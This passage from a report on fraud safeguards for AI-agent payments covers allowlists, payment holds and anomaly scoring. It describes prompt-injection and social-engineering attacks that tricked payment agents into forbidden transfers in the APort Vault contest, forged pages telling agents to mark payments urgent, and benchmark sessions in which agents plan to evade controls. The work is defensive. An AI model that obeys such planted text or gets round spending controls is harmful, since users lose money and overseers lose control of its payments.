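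The check also doesn't cover every payment an agent might make. Under *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (Better Regulation, 2024), EU banks must offer it before the payer authorises a transfer, whichever channel the payer uses. That presumably includes transfers an agent sets up through software. But Siebrecht notes in a legal commentary that payers who aren't consumers may waive the check. Businesses are also the most likely to use agents that pay on their own. The two services cover only bank transfers, whereas a stablecoin payment over x402 goes to a wallet address, for which usually no bank holds a registered name to check.

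### The APort Vault experiment

Before each payment, a program checks whether the payee's account number, merchant number or wallet address is on an allowlist, and refuses the payment if it isn't. Nobody has to interpret a warning. The five assumptions about human payers don't matter, because the program refuses in the same way whether the agent is fast, erratic or deceived.

The largest test of this on AI agents began as a public contest. Between March and August 2026, contestants tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its rules, for a share of $6,500 in prizes. They wrote 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions, nearly all in one week in March. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash (*APort Vault*, 2026).

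Each attack ran in two conditions. In one, any transfer the model requested went straight through. In the other, a fixed program first checked each request against the written rules and blocked any that broke them. The models, prompts and settings were the same in both. Some runs used only the attacker's last message, and others used the whole series.

The contest had five levels. The agent could pay anyone at the first level and nobody at the fifth. The table gives results for the three levels in between, which are the informative ones. Their rules allowed payments to one or three named payees, up to a limit set between $500 and $2,500.

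| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden payee | 140 | 0 |

With the check in place, no forbidden payments went through, but 25,370 runs still included a successful payment to a permitted payee. The check refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested, 148 of them because the payee was not on the list. Some runs were never completed, so the two conditions did not cover exactly the same runs. Among the 68,970 pairs of runs matched by model, attack and replay method, there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

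In 103 attacks, the contestant planted false evidence that an earlier check had approved the payee. These attacks produced 112 of the 140 forbidden payments and misled seven of the 14 models. They had no effect on the external check, which compared the actual payee with the actual list and did not use the conversation.

None of the 69,297 runs produced a forbidden payment, but Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the true rate at 0.38% per session. The runs at these three levels came from 790 contest sessions. Sessions are the fairer unit to count because one contestant's attempts resemble each other and each attempt ran on many models. If the true rate were 0.38%, the chance of seeing no forbidden payments in 790 sessions would be about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. Treating all 69,297 runs as independent would have given a bound of 0.0043%, which is far too low.

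The zero failures are less surprising than they seem given the number of runs, because the experiment counted a failure when money reached a payee outside the list, and the check refused all such payees. A failure would have required a fault in the program or a way around it. Finding neither in thousands of attacks is useful, but more attacks of the same kind would not add much.

Attackers could still make the agent pay. Nearly all the successful payments came from the fourth level, where the agent had instructions to pay one approved address whenever a request had the right codes. About four in five runs at that level led to a payment request. Uchibeke did not judge whether those payments were legitimate. With a real company's list of approved payees, an attacker might get an agent to buy $400 of unneeded ink from an approved supplier. That is a much smaller problem than sending the attacker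 $400, unless the attacker works with the supplier or the supplier also sells gift cards.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments even without the check, but choosing a good model probably doesn't give much protection against new attacks. No attack at these levels worked on more than five models, so changing models would probably stop a known attack. But the weaknesses varied from model to model, so a different attack might work on the new one.

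Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the experiment, and also founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. The data are public, so others can recount the payments. The experiment used a simulated bank with one payment tool. Every attack came through a chat with the agent, so the experiment did not test instructions hidden in a web page that the agent visits while working for an honest user.

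The experiment included no legitimate tasks, which is the biggest gap for anyone considering such a check. All 187 refusals were responses to attacks, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. A real office would also need to know how often the agent tries to pay a legitimate supplier that isn't on the list.

### Who can edit the list?

Like a spending cap, an allowlist that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent to obey it, and the 140 forbidden payments show that it may not. An external check avoids this problem only if the agent never holds the card number or the wallet key. Instead, the agent sends the payee and amount to a separate program, which holds the keys and the list and pays only if the payee is on the list. The check adds little delay, with Uchibeke citing a median of 53 milliseconds from earlier work on the same check.

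The program has to check the account that will receive the money against the list. Suppose the list contains only the name "Hotel Avenida", and the program relies on the agent to say which account belongs to that hotel. An agent deceived by a forged website will give the forger's account, and the program will pay the forger.

If the agent can edit the list of approved payees, an attacker has to get it to take two steps instead of one, adding the payee and then paying. Letting an agent open its own AWS sessions creates the same weakness. An agent that uses its user's ordinary bank login may be able to add payees even if nobody intended it to.

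Changing an existing entry is as dangerous as adding a new one. In a common invoice scam, a criminal poses as one of a company's suppliers and writes to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. An agent that handles supplier email and can update the company's records may enter the criminal's account number under the supplier's name. If the payment program builds its list of approved payees from those records, it will then approve the payment. So the agent must not be able to edit the supplier records or the list.

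It is safer for the agent to propose a payee and a person to add it, using a login the agent doesn't have. Larger companies can also prevent whoever adds payees from releasing payments. The person adding a payee should get its details from somewhere other than the message that prompted the change, for example by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

A name check is much more useful at this point than when the agent pays. The person reading the result knows which business they meant, and has to check only once per supplier instead of once per payment. Britain's service already checks the name when a customer adds a payee or changes its account details. But a victim who has been persuaded to add a fraudulent payee gets no further warning when sending it more money, as the Payment Systems Regulator noted in 2021. An agent could then keep paying that account up to its cap every month.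 Some banks also delay the first payment to a new payee, which gives the user a chance to catch the mistake.

Entries should expire too. A hotel that the user approved for one night in Lisbon should not still be on the list a year later, when someone else may control its website or account.

### Paying strangers

An allowlist suits an agent that reorders ink from three suppliers. It works poorly for an agent told to find the cheapest printer, because the cheapest seller may well be one the user has never heard of. Limiting the agent to familiar shops would remove much of the benefit of having it search.

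Putting a large marketplace on the list lets the agent choose among thousands of sellers while paying a single approved company. Some of those sellers may be dishonest, and the program can't distinguish between them if the payment request names only the marketplace. To approve or refuse individual sellers, the program would need the marketplace to send each seller's identity with the request. Name matching has a similar gap. According to the Euro Banking Association, when a company collects money for others, Verification of Payee may check only the company's main account and not the sub-accounts beneath it.

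The user can approve a kind of business instead of naming each one. Card networks assign merchants category codes, and many company cards already use them to block certain purchases. If an agent's card works only at hotels, the agent can't use it to send money to a cryptocurrency exchange, even if an attacker has complete control of the agent. It can still pay a fake hotel that has opened a merchant account under the right code. Categories are also broad, so an agent allowed to buy milk at a supermarket may be able to buy gift cards there too. Category codes don't help with ordinary bank transfers, which don't carry them.

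Another option is to accept any merchant whose identity a card network, marketplace or payment firm has verified. This should work well against copies of real shops, like the fake British retailers that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, because the copy can't receive money through the real retailer's account. The payment program has to check with the verifier directly, since a forger can put a "verified" badge on any page. Verification is less effective against a properly registered company that takes orders and ships nothing, and it doesn't stop a genuine company from charging too much. It also makes the user dependent on the verifier, which may earn fees from every merchant it accepts.

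The user could also let the agent pay anyone, but only a small amount until the first order has arrived. A limit of $25 per new seller needs a total limit across all new sellers, such as $100 a month, because one criminal can run 40 fake shops. Even with both limits, a fraudster can deliver a $20 cable to gain trust, then take $900 for a laptop and never send it. The approach also fails for purchases that can't start small, such as a $400 hotel room.

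Of these options, verification is probably the most useful for a single large purchase, because it is the only one that establishes who the seller is before the user pays. Small first payments make more sense for frequent cheap purchases, where the user can afford to lose a few and soon learns which sellers deliver. Category limits are worth adding to either when the agent pays by card and has a narrow job, since they barely restrict an honest agent.

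The user in Lisbon could combine them by letting the agent pay up to $400 by card to any verified hotel, and nothing to anyone else. If the best room were in an unverified guesthouse, the agent could still send the user the details, but the user would have to wake up and add the payee.

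## What does a delay achieve when the payer is an agent?

If the agent in Lisbon tries to pay an unverified guesthouse at 3 a.m., the bank can hold the payment until the user wakes up instead of refusing it or letting it through immediately.

Banks delay some human customers' payments to give a deceived customer time to reconsider and others time to spot the fraud. An agent is unlikely to reconsider, so delaying its payment helps mainly if someone else checks it before it goes out.

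### What starts the wait

A new-payee hold delays an account's first payment, or first large payment, to a payee. A cooling-off period follows a risky request or a change of settings, such as registering a new phone. In an investigation hold, the bank stops a payment that looks wrong.

Singapore uses both new-payee holds and cooling-off periods. Its banks must impose a wait of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or starts a first transfer to a new payee, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), which surveys other countries' rules. The bank may suspend or limit payments from the account during the wait, so a thief who has just taken it over may not be able to empty it during that time.

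Singapore later added a hold on payments that rapidly drain large accounts. Such a hold could protect a savings account that an agent can reach, but it wouldn't help a user whose agent loses the $200 in a small wallet.

Sweden's bankers' association announced a package of measures in May 2024 that included cooling-off periods, extra confirmation for new payees and limits on unusually large payments. The association left the design to each bank, so there is no single Swedish delay to evaluate.

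Britain relies on investigation holds. A bank must normally get the money to the payee's account by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, it can take up to three more days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by that deadline, as FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains. If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can hold the payment until the end of Friday. It must tell the customer about the delay and how to unblock the payment, and compensate them for any interest or late fees, according to FStech's *UK Banks to be given extra time to investigate fraud*.

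The suspected fraud or dishonesty must come from a third party, which can include the payee, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. A forged hotel website would meet that test. If an agent booked three genuine hotels by mistake, the bank couldn't use this power to hold the second and third payments, because nobody was dishonest.

### India's one-hour proposal

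In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed delaying ordinary transfers even when they showed no sign of fraud. People in India had reported about 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹229 billion, up from 260,000 worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021. The RBI said that most were now authorised push payment (APP) frauds, in which the scammer keeps pressing the victim to act quickly, leaving no time to think. It argued that a short delay would interrupt this pressure.

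The rule would have covered transfers of ₹10,000 or more by individuals, sole traders and partnerships. The bank would provisionally debit the customer's account and wait an hour, during which the customer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain its suspicion and ask the customer to confirm. If the customer still wanted to pay, the bank would send the money.

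Payments above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. A delay with that threshold would therefore have exempted small payments and still covered nearly all the losses, at least at first. But those figures come from a period when criminals had no reason to keep payments under ₹10,000.

The proposal exempted payments to merchants, because payment firms vet merchants and payers can usually open card-style disputes. A shopping agent mostly pays merchants, so the delay would seldom have applied to its payments.

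In May, Rajesh Bansal, a former head of the RBI's innovation hub, criticized the plan in *Don't Build Speed Bumps on India's Digital Expressway* (2026). He argued that the plan treated a symptom, and that the real problem was weak identity checks and mule accounts.

The RBI's November draft omits the one-hour delay. It also omits a plan to freeze incoming money above an annual limit until the account holder showed that the money was genuine, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). MK reported that banks may still add a cooling period before payments resume after a customer has switched them off.

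Under the RBI's proposal, customers can also choose to have a trusted person approve large transfers, and the bank cancels any transfer that person doesn't approve within an hour (Deccan Chronicle, *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers*, 2026). In April's version, the payment went ahead if nobody acted within the hour. The change matters a great deal when nobody is watching the payments.

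### An agent doesn't sleep on it

A delay can help some people. Charlotte Cowles, a financial-advice columnist, put $50,000 in a shoebox and gave it to a stranger less than 12 hours after a scammer first called her. The scammer had persuaded her not to tell anyone, including her husband. Moore uses her case in *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance* to show how much such scams depend on speed and isolation. A day's delay would have given her time to talk to somebody.

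A delay doesn't help an agent that has booked a room through a forged website, because the agent reads the same page again afterwards. A language model's answers vary somewhat between runs, so the agent may notice the forgery the second time. But it would be about as likely to notice if it reread the page after one second instead of 12 hours.

A delay could still help if new information arrives in the meantime. For example, other victims might report the forged website, and the payment program could check a list of known frauds again just before releasing the money. But at one large British bank in 2021, victims took an average of 5.6 days to report scams by people posing as police or bank staff and 53 days to report investment scams, according to evidence that UK Finance gave the Treasury. A hold of a few hours would usually end before the first report.

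### Who looks during the hold?

Suppose a bank holds 100 fraudulent payments of $400 each. A reviewer looks at half of them before the hold ends and recognises the fraud in 60% of those, so the reviewer stops 30 payments and saves $12,000 of the $40,000.

If the agent reviews its own payments, it can check all 100 within seconds. But it has already approved them all, so it might recognise only 5% as fraud. The 5% is an assumption, but the true figure will probably be low for any agent that rereads the same material. The table compares these cases with a one-hour hold in the middle of the night, when the only reviewer is the user, who is asleep. It shows how many frauds are stopped if the bank pays when the hold ends, and how many if it cancels instead.

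| Reviewer | Payments reviewed in time | Frauds recognised among those | Stopped if the bank pays by default | Stopped if the bank cancels by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 50 | 60% | 30 | 80 |
| The agent itself | 100 | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Sleeping user | 0 | – | 0 | 100 |

Cancelling payments by default stops more fraud than paying by default, but it also blocks many honest payments. Suppose 1,000 payments are on hold and ten are fraudulent. With the independent reviewer, paying by default stops three frauds and cancelling by default stops eight. Cancelling also blocks 495 honest payments that nobody had time to review, or 99 for each extra fraud stopped. The estimate for Pix would justify only about 20, although an agent could resubmit many of the cancelled payments in the morning.

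A hold works better if it lasts long enough for the reviewer to see the payment. The right length for a human victim depends on how long a scammer can keep up the pressure, while for an agent it depends on when the reviewer is available. If a hold starts at 3 a.m. and the user wakes at 7 a.m., a one-hour hold ends before the user can see the payment, but a five-hour hold leaves an hour to review it.

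The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the agent. If the user sees only the agent's summary, "Lisboa Stay, one night, $400, within budget", they will probably approve the payment. They need to see the payee's registered name and account, how the agent found the website, and their original request.

A second AI model could do the review while the user sleeps. The models in Uchibeke's experiment had different weaknesses, so a second model would often resist an attack that fooled the first. But an attacker who knows two models will read a page can write it to deceive both. Giving the second model only the user's request and independent records about the payee is safer, because it then never reads the attacker's text.

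Review capacity also limits what a delay can achieve. British banks' systems raised alerts on between 0.04% and 0.2% of payments, according to UK Finance. A person making 500 payments a year would cause about one alert a year at the higher rate. At the same rates, an agent making a hundred one-cent data purchases a minute would cause between 58 and 288 alerts a day. Nobody will investigate that many alerts over one-cent payments, so holds on the agent's payments would need to depend on amounts and running totals.

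The agent's reaction to the hold can also cause problems. It may treat the delayed payment as failed and book a second hotel, and the user may wake up to two pending bookings and approve both. It may also switch to a payment method with no hold. The bank therefore has to tell the agent clearly that the payment is pending. The held money should also stay reserved in the agent's budget, as it would for an unconfirmed booking.

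### What the figures show

Before the law clearly allowed it, one UK bank was already holding some payments past the next-day deadline. UK Finance, which was lobbying for longer holds, gave the bank's figures to the Treasury. Of the scams the bank confirmed after an alert, it resolved 92% on the same day, 2% the next day and about 5% later, so the extra days mattered for roughly one confirmed scam in 20. Those scams probably made up a larger share of the money, because UK Finance says that slow cases tend to be investment and romance scams, in which victims lose large sums.

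A second bank cancelled any payment still in doubt at the deadline, which happened after 38% of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment after 8% of alerts, and the bank never found out what happened in the other 30%. Some of those customers may have changed their minds and others may have paid through a different bank, so the bank can't count all of these cancellations as prevented fraud.

UK Finance also described the case of an 82-year-old woman who wanted to send £475,000 to a man she considered a close friend. Her bank refused repeatedly, which gave other people time to intervene. Police visited her, and her family eventually convinced her that it was a scam. In another case, a 76-year-old woman lost £262,000 to an investment scam even though police came to the branch and her bank blocked her account several times. She went in each time to have the block removed. The bank thought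 it had no legal right to hold her money any longer, but a few more days might not have helped, because she realised the truth only when the scammer stopped contacting her.

The industry also says the Banking Protocol, under which bank staff can call the police about a suspected scam, prevented more than £200 million of losses from 2016 to about early 2022. This total includes the effect of police visits and staff training, and some customers might have decided not to pay even without intervention.

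According to Frontier Economics, the average monthly value of APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024, when the power to delay payments began, than in 2023. It is unclear how much of this fall was due to delays, because banks also had to start reimbursing most victims that October, which gave them a strong reason to stop fraud by any means. Both rules applied to the whole market, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier did not evaluate the delay power.

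Eight payment firms told Frontier Economics they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments. But firms gave no comparable figures for how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. Many respondents to an industry consultation by the FCA, the UK regulator that wrote guidance on the power to delay payments, asked how it would monitor and evaluate the results.

None of these British figures isolates the effect of a delay, and all the payers were human. The RBI cited no trial in support of its one-hour proposal. Based on the British figures, a hold seems most useful when somebody independent acts during it, but they can't be used to estimate how much fraud it would prevent for human customers or for agents.

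### Delays that the payer can't lift

The woman who lost £262,000 could get each block removed by visiting her branch. Moore's 2025 proposal is meant to prevent this by having customers choose, before any scam begins, restrictions that cannot be lifted during one.

Under the proposal, a payment above a threshold would wait at least 24 hours, and the bank would notify a trusted contact. The wait could last up to 30 days unless the contact confirmed that the payment was legitimate. Moore suggests a default threshold of $10,000 or $15,000, which customers could adjust. They could change the settings only when no large payment was pending, and the changes would take effect after a delay.

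Between 2021 and 2023, Americans reported about 150,000 scams a year of the kinds Moore thinks this could stop, with an average loss of about $34,000. The default threshold is well below that average, but a few very large losses probably raise the average, and some types of scam have much smaller average losses. Extortion victims lost about $1,500 on average, so the default threshold would miss most of those payments.

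Moore expects banks to resist, since US banks usually don't have to repay victims but would bear the cost of the delays. An abusive partner who is the trusted contact could also stop someone from withdrawing the money they need to leave. When a workshop participant raised practical objections, Moore agreed that the idea was still very far from usable.

The proposal suits agents better than people in one respect. A customer who adopts it for their own payments gives up some control over their money, but a user who applies it to an agent can keep the power to release held payments, using a login the agent doesn't have. The original problem returns only if a criminal also deceives the user, for example by phoning to say that a held payment is urgent and safe.

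Moore expects scammers to adapt by splitting large payments or waiting out the delay. He counts both as partial successes for the control because the victim gets more time to see through the scam. This is less reassuring for agents, because a deceived agent doesn't use that time, and an attacker's text can stay on a web page for days without anyone having to keep up the pressure.

Delays on changes to an agent's settings are probably more useful than delays on its payments. Users don't often raise a cap, add a payee or authorise a new agent, and these changes are seldom urgent. If somebody breaks into the user's account at 2 a.m. and raises the agent's monthly cap from $400 to $5,000, a 12-hour cooling-off period gives the user the morning to notice and cancel the change. Lowering a cap should take effect at once, because a wait would prolong the danger.

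### What a delay costs, and how to avoid it

Waiting a day does almost no harm when an agent orders ink a week before the printer runs out, since nobody is standing at a checkout. But a flight price may last only ten minutes, and someone else may book the last hotel room during the delay. The British compensation rule covers interest and late fees, but it doesn't clearly cover the extra price of a more expensive hotel.

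Delays can do more harm when the payer is a business. One firm told Frontier that business payments tend to be larger, and that delaying them can disrupt payroll, supply chains and property deals. An agent that pays a company's staff or suppliers should therefore submit payments early enough to leave time for a hold.

New-payee holds also affect some agents much more than others. An agent that buys only from three regular suppliers faces three holds in total. An agent that searches the whole web for the cheapest seller may face one on nearly every purchase, and these purchases carry the greatest risk of a fake shop.

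The RBI planned to let customers exempt urgent payments or trusted payees, and acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to use the exemptions. An agent may be even easier to persuade. If it can mark its own payments as urgent, a forged booking page only needs to include an instruction to do so. Only the user should be able to claim an exemption, through a channel the agent doesn't control. A bank's message explaining how to unblock a payment should also reach only the user through such a channel, because if it goes to an email account the agent reads, the agent may follow the steps.

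A per-payment threshold, like a per-payment cap, is easy to avoid by splitting a payment. Under the RBI's April proposal, someone could send ₹200,000 without a delay by making 21 payments of less than ₹10,000 each. To prevent this, the threshold has to apply to a running total.

If the hold applies only to the first payment to a new payee, an attacker can also avoid a hold on a large payment by getting the agent to send $1 today and $400 tomorrow. A hold on the first large payment would still delay the $400.

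### Holding the payment or reserving the money

Some of these problems arise because a held payment gives the seller no assurance that it will be paid. If the bank holds the $400 overnight, the hotel may not know that a payment is on its way, and it can sell the room to someone else. The bank could instead reserve the $400, assure the hotel that the money is there, and pay once a condition is met, such as the user's approval the next morning. The hotel then has a reason to keep the room, and the agent can't spend the same $400 elsewhere.

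The RBI's provisional debit was a partial version of this. It would have set the customer's money aside, but it offered the payee no assurance, since the customer could cancel for any reason. With any reservation, the longer the user can cancel freely, the less it is worth to the payee. A hotel might accept a cancellation deadline of 9 a.m. but refuse to hold a room for a week.

Card payments already reserve money, but the seller usually decides when to collect it. A real hotel may wait until the guest arrives, while a fake one will collect at once, leaving the user to dispute the charge. To protect the user from a dishonest seller, the release has to depend on something the seller doesn't control, such as the user's approval or a payment program that waits until check-in.

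Neither method suits systems such as x402, in which the buyer pays before delivery. Delaying a payment for data by 12 hours also delays the data, so an agent that needs current prices gets outdated ones. If the agent only reserves the money, the seller has to send the data before payment is certain. The buyer could then read the data and cancel, and the seller couldn't take it back.

A third party could hold the money and pay the server once the data arrived. But it would have to judge whether the data matched the agent's order, which could easily cost more than a one-cent purchase. The funded sessions that Stripe and Tempo offer don't solve this either, because the agent spends the money without a pause before each charge.

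For such systems, a delay makes more sense when the user adds money to the wallet. Suppose a top-up requires the user's login and takes 12 hours. A hijacked agent can still spend everything in the wallet within seconds, but it can't get more until the user has had 12 hours to notice the loss.

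## Can anomaly scoring recognise a bad agent payment?

A bank can't hold every payment an agent makes until the user can check it, so it needs a way to pick out the few that look wrong. Banks usually use an anomaly score, a number that estimates how far a payment departs from expected behaviour, to decide whether to allow the payment, send it for review or block it.

### How a score becomes a decision

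Suppose one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A new payment goes to a payee the customer has never paid, which is five times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones. The amount is unusually large (four times as common), and the device is unfamiliar (six times as common). If these signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of fraud by 5 × 4 × 6 = 120, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 11%.

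Several signs of fraud can appear together for one innocent reason. For example, a customer on holiday may pay a new payee at an odd hour from a new place. Banks therefore train models on past payments to learn which combinations of signs suggest fraud. One common kind, gradient-boosted trees, adds up the results of many small decision trees, each of which checks a few details of the payment.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model at the payment company Ant International. For each card payment, the system collects the payment's details, the payment histories of the user, card and device, and a summary of the user's links to other users. The model turns this data into a score, which a separate program combines with the company's rules to reach a decision. The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds.

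The bank sets thresholds that determine how it handles each score. It might allow payments with a fraud probability below 5%, review those between 5% and 50%, and block the rest. The 11% payment would then go to review. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more legitimate payments. A firm can also set a threshold based on how many payments it is willing to stop. Ant's system, for example, acts on the 0.5% with the highest scores.

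### A thousand frauds in a million payments

Because fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly legitimate payments. Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and that a detector flags 70% of the fraudulent payments (its recall) and 1% of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). It would flag 700 fraudulent payments and 9,990 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
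|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 6.5% of the flagged payments are frauds, so the detector flags about 14 honest payments for each fraud. That is within the 20 or so that the estimate for Pix would justify. But the detector flags more than 1% of all payments, at least five times the alert rates that British banks reported. If fraud were as rare as it is on Italian instant transfers, about 12 in 100,000, the same detector would flag 119 honest payments for each fraud.

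The fraud rate in the test data can make a detector look much better than it would be in use. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), a detector flagged 1,141 of 4,064 frauds and 190 of 114,044 legitimate payments, so 86% of its alerts were correct. But 3.4% of the test payments were fraudulent. With the same error rates and one fraud per 1,000 payments, about 14% of its alerts would be correct.

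### Scores on real card payments

The best recent evidence comes from a test that Ant ran on 30% of its platform's payments between June and October 2026. Ant randomly assigned each payment to one of three models. For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without blocking any, which made the comparison fairer because a company that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

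The new model ranked 29.79% of the payments that later proved bad among the riskiest 0.5%, so flagging only that 0.5% would miss about 70% of the bad payments. The gradient-boosted trees ranked 7.39% of them that high, and a more recent model that Ant already used ranked 16.52%. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, the new model would flag about 16 honest payments for each fraud it caught, compared with 67 for the trees.

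From August 3, each model chose which payments to stop, again 0.5% of them. Chargebacks, as a share of the value of successful payments, were 28% lower with the new model than with the trees. Ant counted only records received by October 25, so later disputes are missing, though random assignment should have spread these fairly evenly across the models. Ant built the new model and ran the test itself.

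Visa has also reported that its own transaction model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over production systems (Yeh and Saini, 2025, *TREASURE*).

Fraud can also come in bursts, which is a problem for a team that can review only a fixed number of payments. *SR-Fraud* (2026) reports 235 frauds in one week of data from a working payment system, and between 38 and 103 in each of the other eight weeks.

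These systems learned mostly, perhaps entirely, from people's payments. Their results show that scoring can reduce card fraud, but not how well it would work on payments made by agents.

### The signals that weaken

Some signals exist only when a person uses a device, a point FICO makes about behavioural biometrics such as typing rhythm. According to Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data*, device and connection data also disappear or become generic when an agent places the order. Riskified also sells fraud detection, but the basic point is hard to dispute.

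In the earlier example, an unfamiliar device multiplied the odds of fraud by six. If an agent always pays from its provider's servers, the device looks unfamiliar for good and bad payments alike, so the bank should ignore the device when scoring them. The fraud probability then falls from 11% to 2%, and the bank would allow the payment instead of reviewing it. If the bank keeps counting the device as a warning, it will overestimate the risk of every payment the agent makes. Location and time of day cause the same problem.

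How much information the bank loses depends on where the agent runs. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test website where they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Most agents that ran on the researchers' computers showed those computers' characteristics, such as screen size. A bank might therefore recognise the user's laptop and not notice that the user was elsewhere. Manus, which runs in the cloud, nearly always appeared as a Linux machine with its clock set to UTC, so its device would reveal little about which customer was paying.

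Typing, scrolling and mouse movements still distinguished agents from people. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that pressed keys usually left less than ten milliseconds between keystrokes. A classifier trained on these behaviours was almost perfect, whereas Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught only one of the seven agents.

A detector with only two categories, human and bot, may have no suitable category for an agent. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four two-category detectors they tested labelled between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. The error disappeared when the researchers added "agent" as a third category. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs and the agent sessions from other tasks, such as filling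 in forms, so some of the difference between human and agent sessions may reflect the task.

But recognising an agent is much easier than recognising a bad payment. An agent on a forged hotel page will paste in the card number just as it would on the real one. Recognising the agent is mainly useful because the bank can then compare the payment with other agents' payments instead of with the user's own habits.

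### The signals that agents add

A bank rarely knows why a customer is buying something, but an agent's mandate and task can show what a purchase is for. If the task is to book one night in Lisbon, a payment for two nights in Porto is suspicious even at a normal price. Comparing payments with the task addresses Mastercard's concern that an agent's payment may be technically authorised but not what the user intended.

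The agent's identity is another new signal. Visa offers merchants a way to recognise verified agents and add that to their existing risk checks. eCommerceNews Australia reported that Visa is also attaching more context to payment tokens, including who is paying, and a trust score based partly on past behaviour. Stripe has tokens that pass on risk signals with an agent's payment, according to its *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*. These signals should help when a thief uses a stolen token from different software, but they are less useful against a hijacked agent, which still has its own identity and token.

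An action log could help more with hijacking. It records what the agent read and did before paying, so it could show that the payee's account number came from a web page the agent had just opened and that the user never mentioned it. The bank would usually need the agent's provider to share the log. Software outside the model should write the log, because a deceived agent's own report of what it did is unreliable.

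### New agents and updated models

An agent making its first payment has no past behaviour for a score to use, which is a serious gap. When Han and colleagues removed payment histories from their model in a test on stored data, the share of bad payments among the 0.5% of payments it scored highest fell from 10.08% to 1.79%. Removing the payment's other details or the links between users reduced performance less.

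Even if an agent has no payment history, the user's card may have one. Stripe says there is a 92% chance that it has seen a given card before. But that history mostly describes how the user shops, which may be a poor guide to how the agent will shop. The bank can't refuse every agent that lacks a history, because then no agent could build one.

An anomaly scorer could start with the habits of other agents that do the same job. Ant's results offer some support for this. For one group of merchants with few labelled examples, a model trained on another merchant's longer histories put 8.67% of bad payments in its top 0.5%, compared with 6.13% for a model trained on the group's own histories. Agents may differ from one another more than these groups of customers did, especially if they run on different AI models.

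A well-established baseline can become outdated when the agent's provider updates the model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models choose among eight products in a mock online shop. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points. The model also went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top, although the products and prices hadn't changed. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 chose in almost the same way in August and late September 2025.

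Suppose 10,000 of a bank's customers use the same agent to buy ink, and an update makes it prefer a different supplier. The bank's anomaly scoring may then flag all 10,000 customers' payments because they go to someone new. If the bank knows which model version each agent runs, it can see that the agents all switched after an update. It should still check the supplier, because a malicious page that many agents read could also make them switch at once.

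### Agentic Commerce Bench

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, September 2026), the most detailed test of scoring on agent payments, measured how often a set of detectors flagged 20 types of fraud. Srivastava and Paul both work at Gordon AI, which sells tools for agent payments.

The payment sessions were artificial, generated using statistics from real ones, including the prices of 1,647 online services and the outcomes of 1,068 payments. Each session contained a series of actions by one agent, its stated reasons, the payment details and whether each payment went through. All the payments used x402.

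Srivastava and Paul designed the sessions so that fraud would not stand out too easily. Each agent's limit was between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so no single dollar amount separated legitimate payments from fraudulent ones. Even among legitimate purchases, 14.6% cost over 15% more than quoted. About a fifth of payments failed, and agents that retried often paid twice.

The detectors checked features such as amounts, prices, payees, past behaviour and duplicate charges, and some also read the agent's stated reasons. The researchers set the thresholds using only fraud-free sessions, aiming to flag no more than 10% of them. They set the threshold on the combined score because seven detectors that each flagged 10% would together have flagged 47%.

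The system flagged 6.5% of 1,821 clean sessions it had not seen before. If it flags a type of fraud no more often than that, it isn't detecting that fraud.

| Type of session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Claimed identity differs from the verified one | 1.00 |
| Seller provokes repeat payments | 1.00 |
| Reuse of an old payment identifier | 0.96 |
| Payment over the agent's limit | 0.90 |
| Amounts that creep upwards | 0.89 |
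| Agent plans to evade a control | 0.72 |
| Stated purpose doesn't match the payment | 0.59 |
| Splitting a payment to stay under a limit | 0.53 |
| Fees added during the purchase | 0.43 |
| Agent follows an injected instruction | 0.38 |
| Malicious text in a tool's description | 0.35 |
| Too many payments too quickly | 0.11 |
| **Clean sessions** | **0.065** |
| Payee substitution | 0.06 |
| Spending disguised through other services | 0.06 |
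| Higher price for this buyer than for others | 0.06 |
| Cheaper service delivered at full price | 0.04 |
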